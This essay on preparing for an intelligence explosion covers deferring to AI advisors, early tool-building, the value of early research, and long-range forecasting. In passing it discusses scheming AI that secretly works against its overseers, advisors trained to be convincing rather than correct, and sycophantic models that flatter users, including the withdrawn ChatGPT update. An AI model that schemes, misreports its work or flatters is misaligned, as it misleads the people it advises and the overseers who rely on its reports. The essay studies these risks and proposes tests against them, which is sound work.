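
Letting an AI advisor decide is a bigger step than asking for its opinion. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny (2026) consider having AI systems do virtually all the work of managing the risks from AI, including making the strategic decisions. They assume that developers have separately made sure the systems are not scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge. They think the systems would still have to meet two other requirements.

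One ability AI advisors would need is good judgement where feedback is poor or absent. They would have to anticipate safety problems and make sound strategic choices under great uncertainty, without first learning from repeated mistakes. The results on research proposals suggest that current models are far from being able to do this.

The systems would also have to be aligned, in the sense that they try to do work well even when nobody can check it. Good judgement doesn't guarantee this. If people can't tell convincing reports from correct ones, and reward a model for reports that convince them, training may teach it to be convincing rather than correct. This is a serious worry because AI can already out-persuade champion debaters, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026.

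An AI advisor could meet one requirement and fail the other, and each failure calls for a different precaution. If the advisor is trying to help but has poor judgement, a second opinion from a differently trained model or a human expert may catch the mistake. If it has excellent judgement but isn't really trying, its errors will be hard to spot, because it can predict which ones its readers are likely to miss. People then need ways to test its effort, such as mixing in questions that look like the rest but whose answers they already know.

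Greenblatt and Stastny would keep long-run decisions about values with humans even when both requirements are met. Their examples are how to govern Earth in the long run and what to do with the resources of space. Both are post-explosion problems, so people who accept this position can't leave such problems entirely to AI. They can ask AI advisors to work out the options and their consequences, but some humans will still have to choose, and they will choose better if they have already thought about the subject.

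### Building tools before the market does

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought), argue that people should speed up the uses of AI that would help humanity handle catastrophic risks. Some would help people reason, for example by forecasting, checking claims or working on philosophical questions. Others would help people coordinate. An AI system could look for a deal that two rivals would both accept, or inspect a sensitive site and report only whether its owner had broken an agreement. Such inspections could allow some treaties that now fail because neither side will let the other's inspectors in.

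Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest three ways to get such tools sooner: producing data for the task, lowering the barriers to adoption, and reserving computing power.

Task data is probably the most practical option for a small team. The Conceptual Reasoning Index rests on only 2,140 ratings of arguments from a handful of people. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven or eight hours in total discussing them. A team working on space governance could do the same with proposed treaty clauses, asking lawyers and diplomats which ones a determined government could evade. The expert opinions that Baig and colleagues collected without discussion agreed little, which suggests paying for discussion as well as ratings.

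Reserving computing power matters because good judgement can require a lot of it. Fable 5 scored 48% on the research proposals at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. During an intelligence explosion, AI companies will be in a race, and they could use any chip reserved for a foreign ministry's questions to improve their models instead. Governments or charities could sign contracts for computing power beforehand, while it is cheaper and developers have less reason to refuse. A developer may break its contract if it decides that its survival is at stake, so a government would be safer with some chips of its own.

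### What a few months are worth

Getting a tool three months sooner can matter even if somebody would have built it anyway. If a century of technological progress takes a decade, three months bring as much change as two and a half years do now. For example, a ministry that gets a good negotiating tool in March rather than June might have it before treaty talks instead of after them.

The gain is worth having only if some important decision falls within those months, or if people use the extra time to prepare for a later one. Anyone proposing a tool should therefore be able to name the decision and the people who would use the tool to make it. A tool to help a particular committee's staff compare safeguards against a coup might meet this standard, while "better strategic reasoning for humanity" is too vague to meet it.

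One objection is that general progress in AI will outweigh any such effort. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how this could happen. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. If a team had spent half a year building software around the older model and made its users 50% faster, it would have done better to wait and switch models. This was a small pilot on a single programming task, but the pattern is familiar to people who have built software on language models.

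The objection is strong against software that compensates for one model's weaknesses. It is much weaker against data, tests and permission to use AI in a government office, because these carry over to a new model as soon as it comes out. General progress also doesn't improve every skill equally, since two leading models scored near chance on research proposals. But scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have climbed steadily for two years, and the index only appeared in August 2026, so the models clearly improved at this kind of reasoning without it.

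The opposite worry is that these tools will speed up AI progress, because a model that is better at planning research can also plan research into more powerful AI. The size of this risk depends largely on whether skill at one kind of hard-to-check work carries over to others. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said this was unclear and suspected that models would already be much stronger if skills carried over easily.

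If AI skills carry over easily from one field to another, companies will produce good strategic advisors while making better AI researchers, and outsiders' work on general judgement will do little except speed this up. If skills do not carry over, people will have to build good advisors on treaties or digital minds deliberately, and this will hardly help anyone build more powerful AI. In both cases, work on specific subjects looks better than work on general judgement. For example, data on which treaty clauses governments evade helps an AI company's research much less than data on which machine learning experiments succeed.

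### Writing questions that AI can answer

People can also prepare questions for AI advisors to work on once the advisors are good enough. This takes few resources and fits the test results, in which current models do well at defined tasks and poorly at open-ended ones. Part of strategy is turning a vague worry into a defined task, and people can do that now.

"How should humanity govern space?" is too broad to be useful. A better question would be: "Suppose one country can launch self-replicating mining equipment within two years. Which limits on claims to asteroids could other countries verify from Earth, and what would the leading country give up under each limit?" This question states a scenario, bears on a choice negotiators might face, and has an answer that an expert could find fault with. A good entry on the list would also specify who needs the answer and by when, which facts would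 change it, and what a plausible wrong answer would look like.

The questions on the list need careful framing, because an AI system may diligently answer a bad question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question it started from. When they compared proposals written for different questions, Fable 5's agreement with the researchers rose to 69%. If the list asks only how to divide up space resources, an advisor may never suggest leaving them alone for a century. People writing a list can guard against this by including the same problem in several forms and asking the advisor which question they should have asked.

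A list like this is useful even before AI advisors arrive. Its owners can test each new model on it to see how fast the advice is improving on their own subject, which no general benchmark can measure.

### Advisors that disagree with their users

A knowledgeable AI advisor can still do harm if it tells leaders what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

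That last result weakens the hope that competition will produce honest advisors, and so does an episode at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it was excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' approval, and that users in small trials had seemed to like the result. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The problem was obvious enough that ordinary users complained within days. Flattery in advice to a president may be harder to catch, because few people will see the conversations.

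A buyer can test an AI advisor for flattery without knowing the right answers. A government could ask the advisor the same policy question twice, once as a minister who supports the policy and once as a minister who opposes it, and compare the recommendations. If the advice changes with the minister's view, neither minister can rely on it. The independent testing organisation that Forethought has proposed could publish these comparisons for every leading model, which could give developers a reason to reduce flattery, since they care about public rankings.

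### Whether officials use the advice

Many officials already have access to AI. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports on a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants used an AI assistant for three months. They estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000-licence pilot and found that most users were satisfied, but found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. In both cases, people mainly used the assistant for routine tasks such as drafting and summarising. The trials show that civil servants will adopt AI for office work, but provide little evidence about whether they would consult it on important decisions.

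Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. Critics objected that nobody had voted for a chatbot, and his office replied that he did not share sensitive information with the tools. But a leader who can't share the relevant secrets with an AI system will get generic advice on the questions that matter most in a crisis.

Procurement can fix part of this. Governments need to run AI systems on secure networks and replace models quickly. Epoch tested Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November, so a ministry that takes a year to approve each version will always be far behind the companies it is trying to regulate. It could instead approve a supplier and a set of security and quality tests in advance, then use each new model as soon as it passes. Staff also need practice, and a useful exercise is to give a team an AI-written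 report containing a serious mistake, such as GPT-6 Astra mistaking failed runs for a discovery, and see whether anyone finds it.

Access and training won't make officials follow advice they dislike. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands on how people respond to advice from algorithms and human experts. The 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched their stereotypes about a group, and the source of the advice made no significant difference. A separate group of 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the civil servants had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud.

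These experiments concerned routine decisions about individuals, and a head of government facing a loss of power has much stronger reasons to ignore AI advice. Still, the experiments suggest that officials will pick and choose from AI advice much as they do from human advice, and that a vivid failure can change their habits. A government that wants to bind itself can write down what it will do if the answer is yes or no before it asks whether a rival's offer is safe to accept. It can also give the legislature and the opposition the same advisor, so that a leader who ignores a warning knows that other people have read it.

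## Estimating what a year of early work is worth

Suppose a funder can pay for work on either a treaty that countries may sign before good AI advice arrives or a question that AI advisors will have months to study. Rough numbers can help the funder choose. They will be guesses, but writing them down shows which ones matter most. People who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, have been working on this timing problem for more than a decade.

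### Reasons to work early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to reduce it. Someone who spends ten years making AI safer may find that another risk mattered more, that policy would have helped more than technical work, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

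Ord also gave four reasons to start early:

- Course setting: a movement that is heading the wrong way gains more from turning round the sooner it does so.
- Self-improvement: people who gain skills or political influence early have more years in which to use them.
- Growth: early recruiting and fundraising can pay for much more work later. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement might bring in a hundred later hours.
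- Serial depth: some work has stages that must follow one another, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should begin by setting a course and building up resources, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real, makes a field respectable or gives new recruits something concrete to work on.

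This advice depends on having plenty of time. When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey saw an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes more than 200 times larger in 30 years but less than doubles in three. If an intelligence explosion may be only a few years away, recruiting loses much of its advantage over doing the work directly.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for more direct work soon. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive. If it arrives early, only the people working today can have helped, so each of them makes more difference than if it arrives late, after many others have had time to work on it.

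The argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need about 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years of one researcher's work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 raises the chance of success as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes only 90 extra years of work instead of 9,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, so one more year of work is worth about 1/*x*, where *x* is all the effort the problem will receive before people need the answer.

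Cotton-Barratt used this to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in the following 50. A few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates. Their medians were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra year of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival. In a second model, where work on a problem attracts more work later, work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

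These results are fragile because the colleagues disagreed so much. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both kinds of work deserved attention, with weak support for doing more on early arrival. AI has since advanced fast enough that early arrival looks much more likely than his colleagues thought.

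### The wait calculation

Writers on space travel have studied a simpler version of the timing problem. A ship that leaves for another star today may arrive after a faster ship that leaves later. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calculated how long a crew should wait before leaving. At 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe, the six light years to Barnard's Star would take 12,000 years. In Kennedy's example, quoted on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, the possible speed doubles every century. To arrive as early as possible, the crew should then leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, figures that also appear in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020).

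If the journey would take *J* years today and the possible speed doubles every *d* years, a crew that waits *w* years arrives after:

*w* + *J* / 2^(*w*/*d*)

*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) gives the example of a journey that would take 100 years at today's speed, when the available speed doubles every 15 years. To arrive as early as possible, the crew should wait 33 years before leaving, and will arrive 55 years from now. Waiting helps only while the journey would take longer than about 1.44 doubling times (21.6 years here), because after that another year of waiting shortens the journey by less than a year.

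The same rule gives a first guess about research. If AI tools doubled researchers' speed every year, and each project had to keep the tools it started with, only projects that would take more than about 17 months if started now would finish sooner by starting later.

*You should delay engineering heavy research*, a post from early 2025, applies the comparison to AI safety. Its author reviewed five papers he contributed to in 2024 and judged about half of them mistimed. One documented a competition to trick language models into revealing secrets, and the models were soon out of date. Another could not wait, because it reported a weakness in commercial models that attackers could have used. The post suggests assuming that coding time halves every year, and asking why a project has to happen now rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering.

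The comparison with starships fails for most early work, though, because a research team can switch to a better model the day it comes out, unlike a ship, which can't change engines on the way. So starting early needn't make the team finish late. The real drawback is that the researchers could have spent their time on something else.

A treaty conference may also end before the better tools arrive, whereas a star stays more or less where it is while the crew waits. People learn from slow attempts, too. One reader of Centauri Dreams described running a calculation for a year in 1982 that a cheap home computer could later do in under two hours. By writing and testing the program, the reader still learned things they would not have learned by waiting.

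Kennedy also assumed fairly steady growth and thought a sudden leap that would justify waiting was unlikely. An intelligence explosion would be such a leap, but it strengthens the case for waiting only if people can be confident that it will come before they need the answer.

### A simple model

A short formula can combine diminishing returns with the arrival of AI advice:

progress = ln(1 + *L* + *qAt*)

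Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *L* is the researcher-years of work humans do early. *A* is the researcher-years of work AI systems do each month once useful advice is available, *q* is the quality of that work relative to human work, and *t* is the months between useful advice and the decision. *A* and *L* had other meanings in the earlier rule about deadlines. Each doubling of total effort adds about 0.7 to progress.

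If, for example, *L* is 100, *A* is 10,000, *q* is 0.5 and *t* is 3, the AI systems contribute the equivalent of 15,000 human researcher-years before the decision. Early work then raises progress from ln(15,001) to ln(15,101), a gain of about 0.007. If the decision comes before the advice instead, *t* is zero, and early work raises progress from ln(1) = 0 to ln(101), a gain of about 4.6.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the decision comes first. The expected gain from early work is:

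0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 0.007 = 0.93

More than 99% of the value comes from cases where the decision comes before the advice. Those cases would supply only half of the value if their probability fell to about one in 700. On these assumptions, a funder comparing two projects should give far more weight to how likely each decision is to come before the advice than to how much research each project would produce.

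That calculation covers all 100 researcher-years, but someone deciding whether to join the field needs to know the value of one more. To turn progress into a chance of success, suppose that a single researcher-year gives almost no chance of solving the problem, that a million would almost certainly solve it, and that each doubling in between adds the same amount to the chance. The 101st researcher-year then raises the overall chance of a solution by about 0.015 percentage points, or one in 7,000. A year's salary would be a low price for that if the problem is how to stop a coup in a powerful country, but a high one if it is a minor point of space law. If only ten researcher-years of work existed already, the next would be worth nearly nine times as much, which is a reason to choose problems that almost nobody is working on.

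The formula also shows that early work can be valuable even when nearsightedness wastes much of it. If 90 of the 100 researcher-years turn out to be useless, the gain when the decision comes first falls from 4.6 to 2.4, because the first few useful years add the most.

### Changing the assumptions

The gain of 0.007 depends on a generous assumption about how much AI will help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that AI research might start with the equivalent of 100,000 expert human researchers, who would do about 8,300 researcher-years of work a month. Setting *A* at 10,000 assumes slightly more work than that, all on a single problem. Most of the work would probably go into improving AI or developing profitable technology instead.

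The table keeps the 20% chance that the decision comes first and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption about AI help | Gain from early work if advice comes first | Share of expected gain from cases where the decision comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.007 | 99% |
| AI work has 1% of the quality of human work | 0.29 | 80% |
| Only 1% of the AI researchers work on the problem | 0.51 | 69% |
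| AI work counts only as its square root, because so much happens at once | 0.59 | 66% |
| 1% of the quality and 1% of the AI researchers | 3.3 | 26% |

In the last row, most of the value comes from cases where the advice arrives in time. The 99% result therefore applies to problems on which AI help is both good and plentiful. For questions whose answers are hard to check, low quality is a realistic assumption, since some leading models have done little better than chance at choosing between research proposals. People will also struggle to benefit much from a large number of reports if they can't tell which ones are right.

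*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that AI work will keep producing progress. In this model, each new generation of AI agents advances research without human help but soon runs into diminishing returns, and human effort then becomes worthwhile again. If AI advisors could do the equivalent of 200 useful researcher-years on a problem and then got stuck, early work would add 0.40, even if millions of AI researchers were available. But this holds only if the humans had worked on the parts that AI can't do, and people are not very good at predicting which parts those are.

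#### Work that has to happen in order

The square root in the table is a crude adjustment for work that people or machines can't do all at once. It doesn't cover steps that take a fixed time regardless of how much analysis is done, such as a year of public consultation on a new law.

The formula would give nine months of early consultation almost no value, because it counts them as a few more researcher-years among thousands. So it is best to use the formula only for work that more researchers would speed up, and to apply the earlier rule about deadlines to steps like consultation.

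#### Work that directs AI advisors

The formula adds human and AI work, but *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) argues that the two may multiply. As AI systems take over research, humans act more like supervisors, and those who understand a subject well get more out of the same AI labour. The post suggests that what researchers learn now could be worth ten times as much once AI does most of the work.

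With the original numbers, work that makes AI research just 1% more useful adds 0.010, more than the 0.007 from 100 researcher-years of ordinary research. Making it 20% more useful adds 0.18. These gains don't shrink when there is more AI labour, because the improvement applies to all of it. A good set of test questions, or a clear explanation of what negotiators need to know, could therefore be worth much more than another paper that AI advisors could have written.

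One commenter doubted that human supervision would hold AI research back for long, and expected the main limit to be whether people could safely use the most capable systems. Another reported getting useful answers from language models only on subjects he almost understood already, because otherwise he couldn't spot wrong answers. Both could be right at different times, since human expertise may be very valuable in the first months when AI gives useful advice and add little once the systems can choose their own questions well.

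#### Work that does harm

The formula leaves out the possibility that more early work could make things worse, for example by giving AI advisors a badly framed question to work on.

Suppose a project makes AI research 20% more useful if it frames the question well, but half as useful if it frames the question badly. With the original numbers, a good result adds 0.18 and a bad one loses 0.69. If the chance of a bad result is above about 21%, the project does more harm than good whenever advice arrives in time. The people most able to influence AI advisors can also do the most damage by misdirecting them, so a funder should want stronger evidence for this kind of work than for an ordinary research paper.

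### How the arrival date changes the answer

People may achieve more by planning for a later intelligence explosion than for an early one, even though an early one leaves less time for slow projects. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work on making the future better if AI doesn't take over, which covers most post-explosion problems, it tentatively favours planning for dates at least ten years away. Takeover is probably less likely in those worlds, so the work is more likely to matter, and people will have more money and knowledge. But those who now have contacts at leading AI companies may lose influence if governments or Chinese companies take the lead. These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. If work aimed at 2045 would achieve twice as much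 as work aimed at 2027, but 2027 is five times as likely, 2027 still deserves more attention. Forethought's rough figures also include the value of a future without AI takeover, which one author puts 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027 and the other 54% higher. Both say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

*Broad Timelines*, a later essay by Ord, recommends planning for a wide range of dates and spreading a community's work across them, because nobody can predict exactly when AI will arrive. A commenter replied that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI arrives early. This argument is convincing for a draft law that can be revised, but less convincing for a treaty signed in a hurry. The objection the commenter took most seriously, but did not accept at the time, was that work on better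 futures might have more effect if AI arrives later.

### What the formula cannot show

The logarithm is itself an assumption, and Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depend heavily on it. Some problems have a threshold instead. Suppose a safeguard against coups needs 1,000 researcher-years of work and is useless until it is complete. With the original numbers, 100 early researcher-years then achieve nothing. If the decision comes before AI advisors can help, they are too few, and if it comes afterward, the advisors can do the whole job without them. If the safeguard needs only 50 researcher-years, early work solves the problem completely when the decision comes first. The logarithmic formula gives the same value, 4.6, for both safeguards. Anyone using it should first ask whether a half-finished result would help the person making the decision.

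A more basic limitation is that the formula counts only progress towards finding an answer. It leaves out whether a minister will read the answer, a rival country will accept it and the people it affects will think it fair. A funder can multiply the result by a guess at the chance of adoption, but adoption often depends on the same early work, because officials are more likely to trust a proposal they helped write.

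The formula's inputs also have to be estimated. Nobody has measured the chance that a particular decision will come before good advice, and a guess of 20% looks as precise in a spreadsheet as a measured 20%. It is safer to try a range of values for each input and see whether the preferred project changes. If it does, finding out more about that input may be the best use of the next few weeks. A team unsure about AI quality, for example, could ask experts to compare AI and human answers to the same 20 policy questions without telling them which are which.

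## Getting feedback before the outcome is known

People usually get better at guessing by finding out how earlier guesses turned out, but those who prepare for an intelligence explosion will rarely get that chance. The explosion may be years away and will happen at most once, so nobody can try a treaty in one explosion and improve it for the next. Success may also be hard to recognise. If a country adopts a safeguard against coups and no coup follows, the safeguard may have worked, or there may never have been a plot.

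Even one clear success would be only weak evidence that a team's method works. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that the team either has a method that gets 80% of predictions right or is guessing, with a 50% chance of being right each time. One correct prediction should raise the funder's confidence in the method from 50% to 62%, while eight correct out of ten should raise it to 87%. A team therefore needs many smaller results along the way, and has to judge how much it can learn from each about the explosion itself.

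### How well people have predicted decades ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters in 1988 and 1997 how likely particular countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or particular regions would secede. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the 25 years had passed (*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, 2024). They had chosen subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

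The main measure was the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast.

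The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The specialists' success at spotting new declared nuclear powers rests on the only three that emerged: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Forecasts of technology have sometimes done well over similar periods. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some of them from a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each had come true, averaging 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. But Kott and Perconti rewrote hedged predictions such as "this may be possible" as "this will be available", so their results don't show whether the forecasters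 were overconfident. They also didn't count technologies the forecasters failed to foresee, though they consider such misses just as serious an error.

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on a test of people who were not professional forecasters. Arb Research scored predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky picked these writers because they were famous for their stories, not for being right. The post's table of results covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

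| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Karnofsky thinks such records are good enough to take forecasts about AI seriously, since the writers put little effort into their predictions and today's forecasters put in much more. Whether the records are good enough depends on how hard the predictions were, which the scorers had to guess. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of the 21 predictions they rated difficult right, and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

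Luke Muehlhauser drew a gloomier conclusion in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities or had much incentive to be accurate, and there was usually no simple baseline to show how hard their questions were. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, but it had some of the same problems.

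The studies agree most about which technologies are predictable. Kott and Perconti cite Albright's review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of the others were. The studies disagree widely about overall accuracy, largely because they score forecasts by different rules. Kott and Perconti contrast the 76% accuracy they found with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts more than ten years ahead. Fye and colleagues required a development predicted for 20 years' time to arrive within six years of the predicted date, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020. The stricter rule is more relevant to deferral, because someone who knows what AI will do but is wrong by ten years about when it will do it could easily defer the wrong problem.

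Karnofsky and Muehlhauser also disagree about what to make of a modest success rate. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45% of its forecasts were accurate, but Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident and judged them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Both points hold, but overconfidence does more harm in early work, because people who are 95% sure of a forecast probably won't prepare for other outcomes, as they would if they knew it had a 45% chance.

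The border forecasts are the most worrying result for most post-explosion problems. The specialists' knowledge gave them no measurable advantage in forecasting border disputes, and predicting whether a treaty will hold or a government will fall is more like predicting a border dispute than predicting a new sensor.

### Forecasting nearer events

Nobody can score a forecast about an intelligence explosion in time to learn from it, but a team can forecast events it expects beforehand. It should choose events that its own view makes likely and a rival view makes unlikely, give each a probability and a deadline, and ask an outsider to score the results. Suppose one team expects governments to settle the ownership of space resources soon and gives a 60% chance that formal treaty talks begin by the end of 2027. A more sceptical team gives 10%. If the talks begin by then, an observer who had thought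 both views equally likely should consider the first team's view six times as likely as the second's.

Short-term forecasts about AI can be quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

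Forecasts made further ahead did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these threats and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, experts had given the actual result a 25% chance and superforecasters only 7%. So the superforecasters' good record on other subjects did not help them foresee it.

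The institute now collects monthly forecasts about AI from a panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new answers to a question the institute first asked in summer 2025, which lets researchers see how opinions have changed. The institute also plans to find out what the most accurate panellists believe about other topics. A funder could commission similar questions about treaties or the treatment of digital minds.

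Scores can mislead if nobody compares them with a simple baseline. ForecastBench ranks AI systems and people on forecasting questions, some of which come with the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* compared 527 entries with the strategy of copying that price. It found that 442 did worse than copying and none did reliably better. Similarly, a team that scores well on treaty questions may only be repeating what diplomats already expected.

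Rare disasters cause a different problem, because a forecaster who dismisses one can score well for decades. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists on average gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no war broke out, but they would have scored worse if one had.

For such risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster strikes, forecasters who gave it 1% and 10% get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the forecaster who said 1% gets twice the penalty. A funder judging forecasts about coups or engineered pandemics should use the logarithmic score.

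Good scores on short-range forecasts may still not help predict the distant future. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that the 2022 tournament's long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls, because each depends on many uncertain steps. Tetlock's study gives this some support. The specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40% on average and the others put it at 42%, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't narrow the estimate.

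### Testing a method on past cases

A team can also test its method on past decisions whose results are known. It applies the method using only the information people had at the time, records the method's recommendation, and compares that with what happened. For example, it could take every arms-control treaty from a given decade, use the method to judge which ones were urgent, and check which opportunities ended early.

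A team should fix a rule for choosing cases before it looks at the outcomes, because people are more likely to remember a treaty that came just in time than a plan that was never needed. Karnofsky did something like this by searching for the "Big Three" of science fiction and accepting whichever names came up. The sample should also include surprises that the method would have missed. Kott and Perconti left such surprises out.

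Hindsight is harder to remove, because a researcher who knows how the Cold War ended can't really forget it, and an AI system may have learned it in training. The team can use obscure cases or disguise the names, but a well-read historian will still recognise many of them. For AI systems, it is better to use events from after their training data ends, as the IdeaTaste benchmark did with research published in 2026.

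Past cases also didn't involve an intelligence explosion, so a method that worked when treaties took ten years and technology moved slowly may fail when technology moves ten times as fast. These tests are therefore better for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. A team that can't tell which opportunities were about to close in the 1990s probably can't tell which are about to close now.

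### Table-top exercises

In a table-top exercise, people play officials, company leaders or rival countries and respond to an invented crisis. The organisers announce new events, and afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong. Other exercises are closer to structured discussions of possible futures.

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, held a one-day exercise of this second kind in Ottawa. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalled. In another, AI remained below human level but disrupted society. The other three involved superintelligence, with several rivals each controlling one, a single actor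 controlling the only one, or nobody able to control it.

The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. Participants also suggested safeguards to stop a company chief, a political leader or a single country from using AI to take control. These ideas are sensible, but the exercise provides little independent evidence for them. The organisers chose scenarios to bring out neglected risks, and the think tank's programme exists to promote international governance of AI. The report recommends international cooperation in all three scenarios that involve superintelligence.

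Games have a similar weakness. In Intelligence Rising, players run rival governments and AI companies, and the designers have to decide what each technology does and how well each strategy works. If the players race towards disaster, the reason may be that the rules reward racing. Games give more trustworthy feedback on practical matters that don't depend on the designers' theory of AI, such as whether any player knows who has the legal power to shut down a data centre.

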